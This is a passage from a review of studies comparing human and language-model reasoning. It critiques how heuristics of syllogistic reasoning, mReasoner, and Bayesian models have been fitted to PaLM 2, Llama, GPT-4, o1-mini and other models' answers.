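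| Uses only the most probable hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ignores λ and uses only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The best-fitting λ was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, which Bazigaran and Sohn interpret as a stronger preference for rules. That is doubtful, because a version of the model without λ (bottom row) fits o1-mini's answers better. The improvement came largely from sets with one example. After the single example 43, the hypothesis with the highest likelihood is the interval that contains only 43. This matches o1-mini's answers, since it rarely accepted any number except the example, while people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that fitted a rule. But λ = 1 excludes all intervals, including the one with only 43. It is the best value within a model that describes o1-mini poorly, so it does not show that o1-mini always uses rules.

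The comparison could expose this problem because it had far more data than fitted quantities. Each set of examples yields 100 response rates, and the best-fitting version has only two adjustable numbers, shared across all 255 sets. By contrast, the model of reasoning, memorisation and guessing fitted two free shares to only two accuracies per question.

The human value of 0.9 cannot show whether any one person mixed rules and similarity, because each human response rate is an average over at least nine people. Some of them may have used only rules while others relied heavily on similarity.

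### Reasoning under uncertainty

Bazigaran and Sohn chose λ using the same answers on which they compared the versions. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) also checked their model on choices they had left out of the fitting. Their game has four buttons. The biased one shows red 90% of the time and green otherwise, and the other three show each color half the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased button. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round, and only the final answer counts.

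Forty-six people played 100 games each, and each language model played at least 1,400 games under each setting. People named the right button in about 61% of games. The best possible strategy would succeed in 67.8% of games, and guessing would succeed in 25%.

This design separates errors in collecting evidence from errors in using it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that each button is the biased one, given the colors the player has seen. Guiomar and colleagues used it to calculate how often each player would have won by naming the most probable button. The gap between that rate and the player's actual win rate measures the loss from using evidence poorly, and the gap between that rate and 67.8% measures the loss from collecting it poorly. In eight models that they tested with both little and extended reasoning, extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor use by 10.9 percentage points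 on average and the loss from poor collection by only 3.0.

Their behavioral model has no separate shares for reasoning and guessing. If a player weighs all the evidence equally and has no favorite button, the probability of naming a button is proportional to

*p*^κ,

where *p* is the probability that it is the biased one and κ describes how sharply the player's choice follows the evidence. Suppose the four probabilities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A player with κ = 0 names the leading button 25% of the time, one with κ = 1 does so 60% of the time, and one with κ = 2 does so 86% of the time. The fitted value was 1.7 for people. For GPT-5 it was 0.7 with little reasoning and 2.1 with extended reasoning.

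A player who mixes reasoning and guessing, naming the leading button in a fixed share of games and guessing in the rest, will choose that button equally often whether its probability is 0.4 or 0.9. Under the formula with κ, the player chooses it more reliably as the evidence grows stronger, so comparing games with weak and strong evidence could distinguish the two accounts. A single fitted κ cannot distinguish them, because a model that used the evidence fully in some games and ignored it in others would probably get an intermediate value. Guiomar and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for the button presses cannot represent sudden switches of strategy.

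The full model also includes memory for earlier evidence, preferences for particular buttons, and tendencies to repeat the last press and to avoid unavailable buttons. For all 38 players (36 combinations of language model and setting, the pooled human data and the optimal strategy), it predicted the held-out choices better than a baseline built from that player's overall choice frequencies. The average gain in log probability was 6.29 per game, so the model assigned the observed choices in a typical game about 540 times the baseline's probability.

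However, that baseline is easy to beat. For Qwen3 32B, κ was only 0.02, so its final answers hardly depended on the evidence, yet the gain was 6.57, slightly more than the 6.52 for people. Much of the gain must come from other parts of the fitted model, perhaps from predicting that players avoid unavailable buttons. A more specific check compares each player's losses with those in games simulated from the fitted model. Across the 38 players, simulated and actual losses correlated at 0.95 for using the evidence and 0.75 for collecting it.

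In a recovery test on simulated players, the fitting procedure generally found the values that had produced the data, except for the memory parameter, β, in players close to guessing. When β is 0, all evidence counts equally. When it is positive, older evidence fades, and when it is negative, the earliest evidence dominates. If κ is near zero, the player's final answer barely depends on the evidence, so the answer reveals little about β. The small model Apertus 8B had a κ of 0.13, so its fitted β of −2.5 only weakly supports the conclusion that it relies on the first few colors.

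## Testing simple heuristics against answers to syllogisms

Estimating a mixture of strategies requires a list of candidate strategies that each predict definite answers. Psychologists have been proposing candidates for syllogisms since the 1930s. *Theories of the Syllogism* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) reviews twelve theories of how people solve syllogisms. Four are simple heuristics, and researchers have since compared their predictions with language models' answers.

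### Four heuristics as rules

1. *Atmosphere.* If either premise is negative (*no* or *some … not*), choose a negative conclusion. If either premise contains *some*, choose a conclusion with *some*. Otherwise choose one with *all* or *no*.
2. *Matching.* Use the quantifier of the more cautious premise, meaning the one that assumes the existence of fewer things. *No* is the most cautious and *all* the least, while *some* and *some … not* tie in between.
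3. *Illicit conversion.* Read "all A are B" as if it also meant "all B are A", and "some A are not B" as if it also meant "some B are not A". Then reason correctly.
4. *Probability heuristics.* Use the quantifier of the less informative premise. From most to least informative, the order is *all*, *some*, *no*, *some … not*.

The last rule comes from *The Probability Heuristics Model of Syllogistic Reasoning* (Chater and Oaksford, 1999), which counts a statement as informative if learning that it is true would be surprising. For most pairs of properties, nothing has both, so statements such as "no bakers are volcanoes" are rarely informative.

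Their model also has a rule for the order of terms in the conclusion. If the less informative premise begins with one of the two terms to be linked, the conclusion begins with that term. Otherwise, it begins with the other premise's term to be linked. In "all B are A, some C are B", the second premise is less informative and begins with C, so the model gives "some C are A". The model's second choice is a conclusion that the first choice makes probable. For example, if the first choice is "no A are C", the second is "some A are not C". The model has two further heuristics. One makes people avoid *some … not* conclusions, and the other makes them answer "nothing follows" when even the more informative premise contains little information.

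Atmosphere and matching never predict "nothing follows", but people gave that answer between 12% and 76% of the time on the 37 forms where it is correct. Neither rule specifies the order of terms in the conclusion, although people prefer some orders. Given "some A are B, all B are C", 15 students in one experiment concluded that some A are C, and 2 gave the equally valid "some C are A". Chater and Oaksford's order rule predicts this preference.

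### Where the heuristics agree

Two forms show why the choice of items matters. The percentages come from six experiments that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird combined.

| | No A are B, all B are C | Some A are B, no B are C |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Some C are not A | Some A are not C |
| Atmosphere | No A are C | Some A are not C |
| Matching | No A are C | No A are C |
| Illicit conversion | No A are C | Some A are not C |
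| Probability heuristics, first choice | No A are C | No A are C |
| Probability heuristics, second choice | Some A are not C | Some A are not C |
| People who answered "No A are C" | 71% | 24% |
| People who answered correctly | 3% | 44% |

(Atmosphere and matching also allow each conclusion with its terms reversed.)

On the first form, all four theories predict the same wrong answer, "no A are C", for different reasons. Atmosphere predicts it because one premise is negative and neither contains *some*. Matching predicts it because *no* is the more cautious of the two quantifiers, and the main probability heuristic does so because *no* is less informative than *all*. Under conversion, the reasoner takes "all B are C" to mean "all C are B", from which "no A are C" would follow. This is one of the best-known errors in the study of syllogisms, but a respondent that makes it could be using any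 of the four strategies.

The second form is a conflict item. Atmosphere gives the right answer by combining the *some* of one premise with the negation of the other. Conversion also gives the right answer, because it does not change the meaning of either premise. Matching and the main probability heuristic give "no A are C". A correct answer is therefore evidence against matching, but does not distinguish atmosphere from sound reasoning.

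Of the 64 forms, atmosphere and matching predict exactly the same conclusions on 16 and overlapping ones on 32. They share no prediction on the other 16, which are the forms that pair a *no* premise with *some* or *some … not*. A test meant to tell the two heuristics apart should concentrate on those 16.

The atmosphere heuristic is hard to distinguish from a general procedure on forms that have a valid conclusion. It gives the right quantifier on 22 of the 27, and fails only on the five that depend on the assumption that every term has a member. Picking one of the two atmosphere conclusions at random would give the right answer on 56% of the 27 forms, compared with about 45% for people. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird therefore regard the forms where nothing follows as the crucial test.

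### Scoring a theory's matches

Across the six experiments, 136 people drew their own conclusions from all 64 pairs of premises. Two of the experiments were a first and second test of the same 20 people. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird counted a response as reliable if at least 16% of the participants in an experiment gave it, compared with a chance rate of one in nine. They scored each theory on its *coverage*, the share of reliable responses it predicts, and its *correct rejections*, the share of the remaining responses it does not predict.

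Coverage alone would reward a theory for predicting everything. If a theory names *k* of the nine possible responses at random, it will cover *k*/9 of the reliable ones on average. Counting the predictions in the published list gives the chance level for each theory:

| Theory | Predictions per form | Coverage expected by chance | Actual coverage | Correct rejections | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
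| Atmosphere | 2.0 | 22% | 51% | 85% | 78% |
| Matching | 3.0 | 33% | 59% | 74% | 71% |
| Illicit conversion | 1.3 | 15% | 44% | 93% | 83% |
| Probability heuristics | 2.5 | 28% | 52% | 79% | 73% |

Matching has the highest coverage mainly because it makes the most predictions. Compared with chance, conversion does best, at three times the expected coverage.

The overall score is harder to interpret. People reliably gave only about a fifth of the possible responses, so the score is roughly

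0.2 × coverage + 0.8 × correct rejections.

A theory that predicted nothing would have no coverage and perfect rejections, and would score about 80%. Only conversion scores higher. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird tested the theories against a baseline of no correct predictions, which even a theory that predicted nothing would pass. They nevertheless concluded that none of the seven theories they scored, including three more elaborate ones, was adequate. Pooling the predictions of the four heuristics gave a worse overall score, 66%, because the pooled list contained many responses that people did not give.

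The 16% threshold is also lenient in small samples. Five of the six experiments had 20 participants, so only four people had to give a response for it to count as reliable. If everyone had guessed at random among the nine options, a given response would have reached that number about 18% of the time.

Conversion's scores should be treated with particular caution because the published predictions do not always follow from the rule. The prediction for "all A are B, no B are C" is "no A are C", but for the same premises in the opposite order it is "nothing follows", although the order makes no logical difference. The prediction is also "nothing follows" for the first form in the table above, where the rule leads to "no A are C".

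These scores are for groups, whose members may use different strategies, so a theory with 59% coverage could describe some people accurately and others not at all. The psychologists who proposed matching found three kinds of participants: those who reasoned well, those who reasoned badly and tended to match, and those who reasoned badly in some other way.

### Atmosphere in Llama and Pythia models

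Bertolazzi and colleagues (2024) applied the four heuristics to language models. They tested twelve versions of older open models, from Pythia with 160 million parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion. Each item gave two premises and the nine options used by Eisape and colleagues. The main test had 640 items, made by filling each of the 64 forms with ten sets of real words.

The models could list several conclusions, and an answer counted as correct if at least one of them was valid. In the *zero-shot* condition, the model saw no worked examples and wrote a short piece of reasoning before answering. Most models did poorly on the syllogism forms that have no valid conclusion. The best, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B, got about 32% of these right, compared with 41% for people.

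Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried two ways of helping the base versions of Pythia 1.4B and Llama 3 8B. In the first, they put five worked examples with invented words in the prompt, either of the same form as the test item or of other forms. In the second, they *fine-tuned* the models, or trained them further, on syllogisms of all 64 forms, again with invented words. The table gives each model's accuracy and the share of its conclusions that atmosphere predicts. The last row gives the share expected if the conclusions were unrelated to atmosphere.

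| Model and condition | Accuracy where a conclusion follows | Accuracy where nothing follows | Wrong conclusions predicted, nothing follows | Wrong conclusions predicted, a conclusion follows | Correct conclusions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 71% | 1% | 83% | 63% | 92% |
| Llama, examples of other forms | 68% | 2% | 62% | 25% | 62% |
| Llama, examples of the same form | 77% | 1% | 48% | 32% | 64% |
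| Llama, fine-tuned | 95% | 97% | 0% | 13% | 65% |
| Pythia 1.4B, zero-shot | 31% | 2% | 24% | 12% | 70% |
| Pythia, examples of other forms | 37% | 2% | 18% | 8% | 61% |
| Pythia, examples of the same form | 43% | 7% | 13% | 9% | 61% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned | 91% | 94% | 97% | 18% | 54% |
| Expected by chance | | | 25% | 12% | 63% |

For syllogisms with no valid conclusion, the atmosphere heuristic allows two of the eight wrong conclusions, so a wrong answer picked at random would match it 25% of the time. For the 27 forms with a valid conclusion, the chance rate is about 12%. The heuristic also allows 30 of the 48 correct conclusions for these forms.

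Zero-shot Llama is far above chance in all three columns. On the forms with a valid conclusion, it gave 268 conclusions, 182 correct and 86 wrong. Atmosphere predicts 168 of the correct ones and 54 of the wrong ones, or 83% of the total, the same rate as on the forms where nothing follows. Llama's accuracy also fits atmosphere. It scored 71% where a conclusion follows and 1% elsewhere, while a respondent that always listed both atmosphere conclusions would score 81% and 0%.

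In one example of this pattern, the model was told that all chickadees are winged animals and all birds are winged animals. It concluded that all chickadees are birds, that all birds are chickadees and that some birds are chickadees. Atmosphere and conversion both predict the first two conclusions, so this item cannot distinguish between those heuristics. A preference for believable conclusions cannot explain the second, because it is false in the real world.

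Pythia's zero-shot errors matched the predictions of the atmosphere heuristic at almost exactly the rate expected by chance, so its low accuracy is not evidence that it uses that heuristic. Worked examples made Llama's answers match the heuristic less closely, but did not lead it to reason soundly. Even when all five examples had the same form as the test item and the answer "nothing follows", Llama almost never gave that answer.

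### Why a high match rate can mislead

Fine-tuning removed most errors, which makes the remaining ones harder to interpret. On syllogism forms that have a valid conclusion, the fine-tuned Llama model gave 329 conclusions, of which 48 were wrong. Conversion predicted 28 of the wrong conclusions, which is 58% of them but only 9% of all 329. It was worse at predicting the model's correct conclusions and its errors on forms with no valid conclusion. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not conclude that the model converts premises.

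Some of the 28 matches may not involve conversion. Bertolazzi and colleagues took their predictions from Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's list, in which conversion leads to "nothing follows" on 12 of the 27 forms with a valid conclusion. A model that wrongly answered "nothing follows" equally often on each of these forms would match conversion on 44% of those mistakes. Fine-tuned Pythia, which overused that answer, had a match rate of 51%.

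A few other predictions changed when they were copied. For example, the 2024 table lists a *no* conclusion as the matching prediction when both premises are *some … not*, although neither premise contains *no*. The atmosphere column is unchanged.

The scoring rule also affects the results, because it marks an answer right if any of its conclusions is correct. In 70% of its answers, fine-tuned Pythia contradicted itself by combining "nothing follows" with some other conclusion. A respondent that always gave "nothing follows" together with both atmosphere conclusions would be marked right on 59 of the 64 forms, or 92%, close to fine-tuned Pythia's 93%. When only the first conclusion counted, Pythia's accuracy on forms with a valid conclusion was 63% in its best run. The combined answers also help explain the 97% in the table, since many of those "errors" came in answers that included the correct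 "nothing follows".

Fine-tuned Llama almost never contradicted itself, and atmosphere does not explain its errors, but it may not have learned a general procedure. It had seen every form in training and the test changed only the words, so a memorised list of 64 answers would have been enough. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore added premises, replacing "all A are B" with a chain such as "all A are D, all D are B". Accuracy fell from 99% with two premises to 94% with three and 85% with four. The model must have learned something more flexible than a list of 64 answers, which would not cover problems with three premises. But a general procedure should not lose accuracy this quickly as the chain grows.

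### Conversion and atmosphere in NeuBAROCO

A second group of researchers labelled problems in advance by the error they might provoke. *Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO* (Ando, Morishita et al., 2023) adapted a Japanese reasoning test into 375 problems in Japanese and English. *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2024) extended the set to 790. In each problem, the model has to classify a stated conclusion as following from the premises, contradicting them or neither.

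An item got the conversion label if reversing an *all* or *some … not* premise would make its invalid conclusion valid. The atmosphere label went to items whose invalid conclusion resembles the premises. Both studies compared accuracy on these items with overall accuracy and found it much lower. But the correct answer to every labelled item is "neither", which the models found hard in general. The fairer comparison is with all the "neither" items:

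| Model, language and set | All "neither" items | Conversion items | Atmosphere items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English, 2023 set | 38% | 26% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5, English, 2024 set | 29% | 18% | 33% |
| GPT-4, English, 2024 set | 50% | 41% | 51% |
| GPT-4 with three examples, English, 2024 set | 62% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4, Japanese, 2024 set | 44% | 44% | 38% |
| GPT-4 with three examples, Japanese, 2024 set | 64% | 74% | 57% |

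The apparent atmosphere effect in English mostly disappears. Conversion items remain harder in English, but the 2024 set had only 66 of them, so GPT-4's accuracy of 41% has a standard error of about 6 points. In Japanese, GPT-4 did no worse on them than on other "neither" items, and with examples it did better.

The atmosphere label also covers conclusions that the atmosphere rule doesn't predict. One item in the 2023 set has the premises "all animals are living things" and "some humans are not living things", and the conclusion that none of the animals are human. The rule predicts a *some … not* conclusion, so a model that strictly followed the rule would not favor the one given. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between different mistakes. GPT-4 often answered "contradiction" when the right answer was "neither", which none of the four heuristics explains.

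Another experiment gives more direct evidence of conversion. Ozeki and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate 90 English problems into statements about sets before answering. A typical mistake was to read "all animals are tomatoes" as meaning that the two sets are identical, which is conversion. But the model mistranslated only 8 problems and answered 18 incorrectly, so misreading the premises can explain less than half of its wrong answers.

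### Newer models

All these results describe models from 2024 or earlier. Abe et al. (2026) review the NeuBAROCO findings in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, but they study whether models show belief bias in deduction and in abduction, the search for a premise that would explain an observation. Poddar and colleagues report that current models are very good at judging formal validity, which makes coverage of errors a weaker test. A model that got 99% of 640 items right would make about six errors. Even if conversion predicted all six, it would describe only 1% of the model's answers.

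## Fitting a model of human reasoning to syllogism answers

A heuristic such as atmosphere selects a conclusion based on the wording of the premises. According to *mental models theory*, people instead imagine a few individuals who fit the premises and draw a conclusion from them. Sometimes they then look for a situation in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false. Eisape and colleagues used a computer version of this theory to interpret the answers of larger and smaller language models.

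### How mReasoner solves a syllogism

The program, mReasoner, is the work of Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2016), in *How people differ in syllogistic reasoning*. Given "some artists are bakers, some bakers are chemists", it might proceed as follows:

1. *Build a mental model.* The program creates a small set of individuals: one who is an artist, a baker and a chemist, one who is an artist and a baker, and one who is an artist.
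2. *Read off a conclusion.* One individual is both an artist and a chemist, so the program concludes that some artists are chemists.
3. *Perhaps search for a counterexample.* The program may add an individual, move a property from one individual to another, or split one individual into two. Here it can split the artist-baker-chemist into an artist-baker and a baker-chemist. Both premises are still true, but no artist is a chemist.
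4. *Revise the answer.* After finding a counterexample, the program either weakens its conclusion or answers "nothing follows". In this case "nothing follows" is correct.

If the program skips the search, it gives the wrong answer from step 2.

Weakening matters for premises such as "no artists are bakers, all bakers are chemists", a form that Ragni, Riesterer and colleagues work through in *Individuals become more logical without feedback* (2018). The first mental model contains artists who are not bakers, and bakers who are chemists, which suggests that no artists are chemists. The program finds a counterexample by making the artists chemists too. The bakers remain chemists who are not artists, so the weaker conclusion "some chemists are not artists" still holds, and it is valid. By this account, the first mental model yields a valid conclusion for only 10 of the 27 forms that have one,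 and the other 17 require a search for counterexamples.

Four parameters control the program:

| Parameter | What it sets |
|---|---|
| λ (size) | The average of the random number that limits how many individuals the program imagines |
| ε (breadth) | The probability of drawing individuals from everything the premises allow, instead of only typical cases. For "all artists are bakers", the typical case is an artist who is a baker, but the premise also allows bakers who are not artists |
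| σ (search) | The probability of looking for a counterexample |
| ω (weakening) | The probability of weakening the conclusion after finding a counterexample, instead of answering "nothing follows" |

To see how σ and ω affect the answers, suppose for simplicity that the program always starts with "no artists are chemists" on the second example, and that every search succeeds. It then gives that wrong answer with probability 1 − σ, the correct answer with probability σω, and "nothing follows" with probability σ(1 − ω).

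Khemlani and Johnson-Laird fitted the program to the answers that 20 students gave to all 64 forms. They sorted the students into three groups by their answers and looked for the parameter values that best reproduced each group's answers. The last three columns show the results of the simplified calculation with those values.

| Group | σ | ω | Correlation with the group's answers | "No artists are chemists" | Correct | "Nothing follows" |
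|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| Intermediate | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| Deliberative | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

For single students, the best of 1,512 parameter settings correlated with the answers at 0.70 on average, and the worst at 0.25. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird chose the settings using these same answers, so the correlations do not show how well the program would predict new ones. The group names may also mislead, because the paper's closing discussion describes the intermediate students as not searching for counterexamples, although their fitted search probability was 0.8.

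### Accuracy, term order and confident errors

Eisape and colleagues tested four sizes of PaLM 2 on 1,920 problems, which they made by filling the 64 syllogism forms with unrelated occupations such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. The models almost never answered "nothing follows" when asked to reason step by step, so most of the analysis covers only the 27 forms with a valid conclusion.

On those forms, people were right about half the time. The two largest models did better than people, but accuracy did not always rise with size: the second-largest model did best, at about 75%. The forms that were hard for PaLM 2 were also hard for people, but the larger models solved some forms that people mostly got wrong, such as "some B are A, no B are C", where people were barely above chance. But every model did very badly on "no A are B, all B are C", and accuracy fell as model size increased.

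People prefer conclusions that run from A to C when the premises run from A to B and from B to C, and conclusions that run from C to A when the premises run from B to A and from C to B. All four PaLM 2 models had the same preferences, and theirs were somewhat stronger. This fits mReasoner, which reads its mental model in the order it was built. But it fits the probability heuristics model equally well, because Chater and Oaksford's order rule gives the same result for every form with these term orders.

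To find confident errors, Eisape and colleagues compared accuracy with *entropy*, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

H = −Σ p ln p,

where *p* is the probability of each answer. Entropy is 0 if a respondent always gives the same answer, and 2.08 if it spreads its answers evenly over eight conclusions. People's wrong answers usually vary, so low accuracy tends to go with high entropy. Eisape and colleagues fitted a line to this relationship and looked for forms with much lower accuracy than their entropy would predict. The three most extreme forms for people were also outliers for PaLM 2. Across all 27 forms, the distances from the line matched the human ones more closely in larger models. The measure ignores which wrong answer a respondent gives, however, so two respondents could be equally confident in different errors.

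Eisape and colleagues also tested three sizes of Llama 2, but called these results preliminary because they had not tried other prompts or settings. Llama 2 was about as accurate as people overall and had a similar preference for term order. It was less like people in which syllogisms it found hard, since it struggled with easy forms such as "some A are B, all B are C". As model size increased, its confident errors matched people's slightly less well.

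### Placing language models among simulated reasoners

Eisape and colleagues then ran mReasoner with six values of each parameter, or 1,296 combinations, and had each combination answer every form 100 times. They discarded the combinations that took more than 60 seconds, which left 923. They described each remaining combination by 216 numbers, which were the probabilities of the eight possible conclusions on each of the 27 forms. They described people and language models the same way.

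*Principal component analysis* finds the direction along which a set of such vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for 77% of the variance among the simulated reasoners. It was closely related to σ, the probability of searching for a counterexample, and less closely to ω, so Eisape and colleagues interpreted it as deliberative reasoning. Larger PaLM 2 models scored higher on it.

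The component was also strongly correlated with accuracy, so the larger models might have scored higher only because they were right more often. To check, Eisape and colleagues set the probability of every correct answer to zero, rescaled the rest and repeated the analysis. The new first component was unrelated to accuracy and correlated at 0.6 with σ. Larger PaLM 2 models still scored higher on it, but larger Llama 2 models no longer scored significantly higher.

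### Why a high score is weak evidence of deliberation

The 77% describes how much the simulated reasoners differ from one another along the first component. It does not measure how well mReasoner explains a language model's answers. A respondent's score on the component is

*t* = *v* · (*x* − *m*),

where *x* is its vector of answer probabilities, *m* the average vector of the simulated reasoners and *v* the direction of the component. The formula gives a score to any vector, including one that no setting of mReasoner could produce.

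Suppose we look at only two of the 216 numbers, and each simulated reasoner has the same value for both, so that the simulated reasoners lie on a line from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.8). A respondent at (1, 0) would get the same score as a simulated reasoner at (0.5, 0.5), although it behaves quite differently on both items. The score alone would not show this difference, but the respondent's distance of 0.71 from the line would.

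The analysis also left out most of the evidence about the search for counterexamples. When mReasoner searches for them, it should often answer "nothing follows" on the 37 forms with no valid conclusion. For example, "some artists are bakers, some bakers are chemists" has no weaker conclusion to fall back on, so mReasoner with a search probability of 0.8 should answer "nothing follows" about 80% of the time. The PaLM 2 models almost never gave that answer, which, taken at face value, contradicts the claim that the larger ones search for counterexamples. The step-by-step prompt may partly explain this, but the scores come from the answers to that prompt.

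Eisape and colleagues also did not fit any rival theory, as they acknowledge. Atmosphere theory could explain several of their results, including the missing "nothing follows" answers. It predicts the right quantifier on "some B are A, no B are C", where the larger models did well, and the wrong one on "no A are B, all B are C", where they did badly. In mReasoner, a respondent that searches more and weakens its conclusions should improve on the second form, but larger PaLM 2 models got worse. Two forms are too few to decide between the theories, but projecting simulated atmosphere reasoners into the same space would show whether they also look deliberative.

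Removing the correct answers does not solve these problems. In the simplified calculation for "no artists are bakers, all bakers are chemists", the only wrong conclusion left is "no artists are chemists", so its rescaled share is 100% whatever the value of σ. The full program makes other errors, and the correlation of 0.6 depends on how often it makes each of them. The shares are also noisy for an accurate reasoner, because a setting that is right 95 times out of 100 leaves at most five answers from which to estimate them. There were also only four PaLM 2 models, and four unrelated scores would match the order of model size by chance one time in 24.

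### What a better comparison needs

A fairer test would calculate how probable each theory makes the language model's actual answers, on all 64 forms and with "nothing follows" included. The logarithm of this probability, the log-likelihood, is

ln L = Σ *n* ln *p*,

where *n* is the number of times the language model gave an answer to a form and *p* is the probability the theory assigns to it. A simulated reasoner may never give a certain answer in 100 runs, so each theory also needs a slip rate, as a constrained latent class does. Otherwise a single slip by the language model could rule it out. Researchers could then compare mReasoner with atmosphere, conversion and the probability heuristics model, with a penalty for the number of adjustable parameters.

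The comparison should also use forms that were not used to fit the parameters. *AI Mental Models* (Anthony, 2026) does this with small neural networks that predict the distribution of people's answers, training each network on about four fifths of the forms and testing it on the rest. One network had separate "intuition" and "deliberation" pathways. Its predictions correlated with human answers at 0.82 using the deliberation pathway and 0.73 using the intuition pathway. The published fit of mReasoner, a program that searches for counterexamples, is about 0.80 on all 64 forms, so a correlation of that size does not require such a program. The deliberation pathway may have predicted better because it had more adjustable parameters (470, compared with 165 for the intuition pathway), rather than because it deliberates, as its name suggests.

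Choosing the held-out forms at random is risky because many forms have a mirror image. For example, swapping the premises of "some A are B, all B are C" and exchanging the letters A and C gives "all B are A, some C are B". A theory tuned on one form has an unfair advantage on its mirror image, so researchers should hold out both.

Researchers should report how far each language model lies from the nearest simulated reasoner. Bombach, Lakshmanan and Ragni (2026), in *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning*, propose a distance between answer patterns that treats some disagreements as larger than others. They describe each conclusion by four yes-or-no features: whether its quantifier is universal, whether it is positive, whether its terms run from A to C, and whether they run from C to A. "Nothing follows" has none of these features, so it differs from "some A are not C" on one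 and from "all A are C" on three. In data from 100 people who took the same test twice, a week apart, a person's two patterns were closer to each other than to other people's. The distance between one person's two patterns could serve as a benchmark for how close a simulation should come. The features come partly from the atmosphere and probability heuristics theories, so the distance is not neutral between theories.

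A *noise ceiling* is the best result any theory could achieve, given how much a respondent's answers vary. Ragni and colleagues estimated this variation for 20 students from a study by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, who took the test twice about a week apart. On average, the students changed 27.5 of their 64 answers, so they repeated 57% of them. If a student's response distribution for a problem stays the same, the probability of their most common answer lies between the chance that they give the same answer twice and the square root of that chance. A perfect theory would then correctly predict between 57% and 76% of single answers. This range is rough because the students' accuracy rose from 58% to 68% between the tests.

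Researchers can measure the ceiling more precisely with language models by sampling two large batches of answers under the same conditions and checking how well one batch predicts the other.

### Predicting individual people

Theories that describe groups well can predict an individual's answers poorly. Riesterer, Brand and Ragni (2019), in *Predictive Modeling of Individual Human Cognition*, tested seven theories on the 139 people whose answers Eisape and colleagues later used. The theories' published predictions were right between 18% and 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Predicting the most common answer among the other 138 people was right 44% of the time. The best neural network, which kept learning from each person's earlier answers, reached 48%.

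Those predictions were the same for everyone. In *Do Models Capture Individuals?*, Riesterer, Brand and Ragni (2020) instead tuned mReasoner and the probability heuristics model to each person. Both models still matched only 40–50% of answers, even though the researchers tuned and scored them on the same data. The probability heuristics model did slightly better, even though it had at most 32 possible settings and mReasoner had 14,641. mReasoner's parameters were also hard to identify. For a typical person, almost five of the 11 values tried for ε fitted equally well.

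mReasoner and the probability heuristics model mostly fit the same people well. Of the quarter of participants whom mReasoner fitted best, 82% were also in the best-fitted quarter for the probability heuristics model, compared with 25% expected by chance. A good fit to mReasoner is therefore weak evidence that a person imagines individuals and searches for counterexamples. The same caution applies to a language model whose answers have been fitted only with mReasoner.

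Much of the remaining variation may be impossible to predict from the answers alone. In *Uncovering the Data-Related Limits of Human Reasoning Research*, Riesterer, Brand and Ragni (2020) simulated 256 people, each using atmosphere, matching, conversion or logic depending on the order of the terms. They replaced a growing share of the answers with random ones and measured how well standard methods could predict the rest. Human answers were about as hard to predict as simulated data in which close to half of the answers were random. A large number of different strategies could make answers just as hard to predict, so this result does not mean that people guess half the time.

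More recently, Bhadra and Ragni, in *Boosting Cognitive Modelling for Human Reasoning* (2025), asked OpenAI's o1-mini to write a program that predicts each person's answers. The program records which type of conclusion the person most often drew from each pair of quantifiers in the first 40 problems, then predicts the same type for the other 24. There are only ten pairs of quantifiers, ignoring order, so the first 40 problems usually include one very similar to the problem being predicted. They reported an average accuracy of 68%, compared with 45% for mReasoner and 49% for the best earlier theory.

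The size of the improvement is uncertain. The program can return several conclusions when there is a tie, and Bhadra and Ragni do not say how they scored such answers. They reported 46% for the atmosphere theory, while the 2019 study found 25% with data from the same experiment, so how researchers implement and score a theory can matter as much as which theory they choose.

### Newer language models

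Nobody appears to have published a similar fit of mReasoner to newer language models. As with the heuristics, an accurate language model would make few errors to fit, and its correct answers alone would not show whether it searches for counterexamples or uses some other general procedure.

Harder tasks still produce enough errors to study. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. They collected 6,261 different errors from people and 4,166 from recent open-weight reasoning models. For each error, they started from a program that solves the puzzle and asked a language model to change a few lines. They kept a changed program only if it reproduced the wrong answer exactly.

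This worked for about half of both human and machine errors. The programs suggest that people and models often use rules that are simpler than the correct one or that explain only some of the examples. Editing tends to shorten programs anyway, so LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure on correct answers as a control. On one set of puzzles, the programs for human errors were 19% shorter than the original, compared with 5% for the control.

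Unlike projection, this method can visibly fail, because an error that no program reproduces stays unexplained. But LeGris and colleagues fitted each program to a single answer, and for a typical human error, two programs reproduced it equally well. They also ran the programs on the example grids that participants had seen. For about 77% of the reproduced errors, the programs got every example wrong. Either people often applied rules that the examples contradicted, or many of these programs are not the rules that people used.

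## Separating the pull of belief from the ability to reason

The theories in the last two sections predict answers from the quantifiers and the order of the terms, whatever the words mean. But people and language models tend to accept an argument more often when its conclusion is believable. Psychologists call this a *content effect*, or belief bias.

A procedure that uses only the form of an argument gives the same answer when the words change, apart from slips. A reliable content effect on arguments of the same form therefore rules out a purely formal procedure. The absence of a content effect does not show that a model uses such a procedure, because the heuristics based on quantifiers also ignore meaning, as does always answering "valid".

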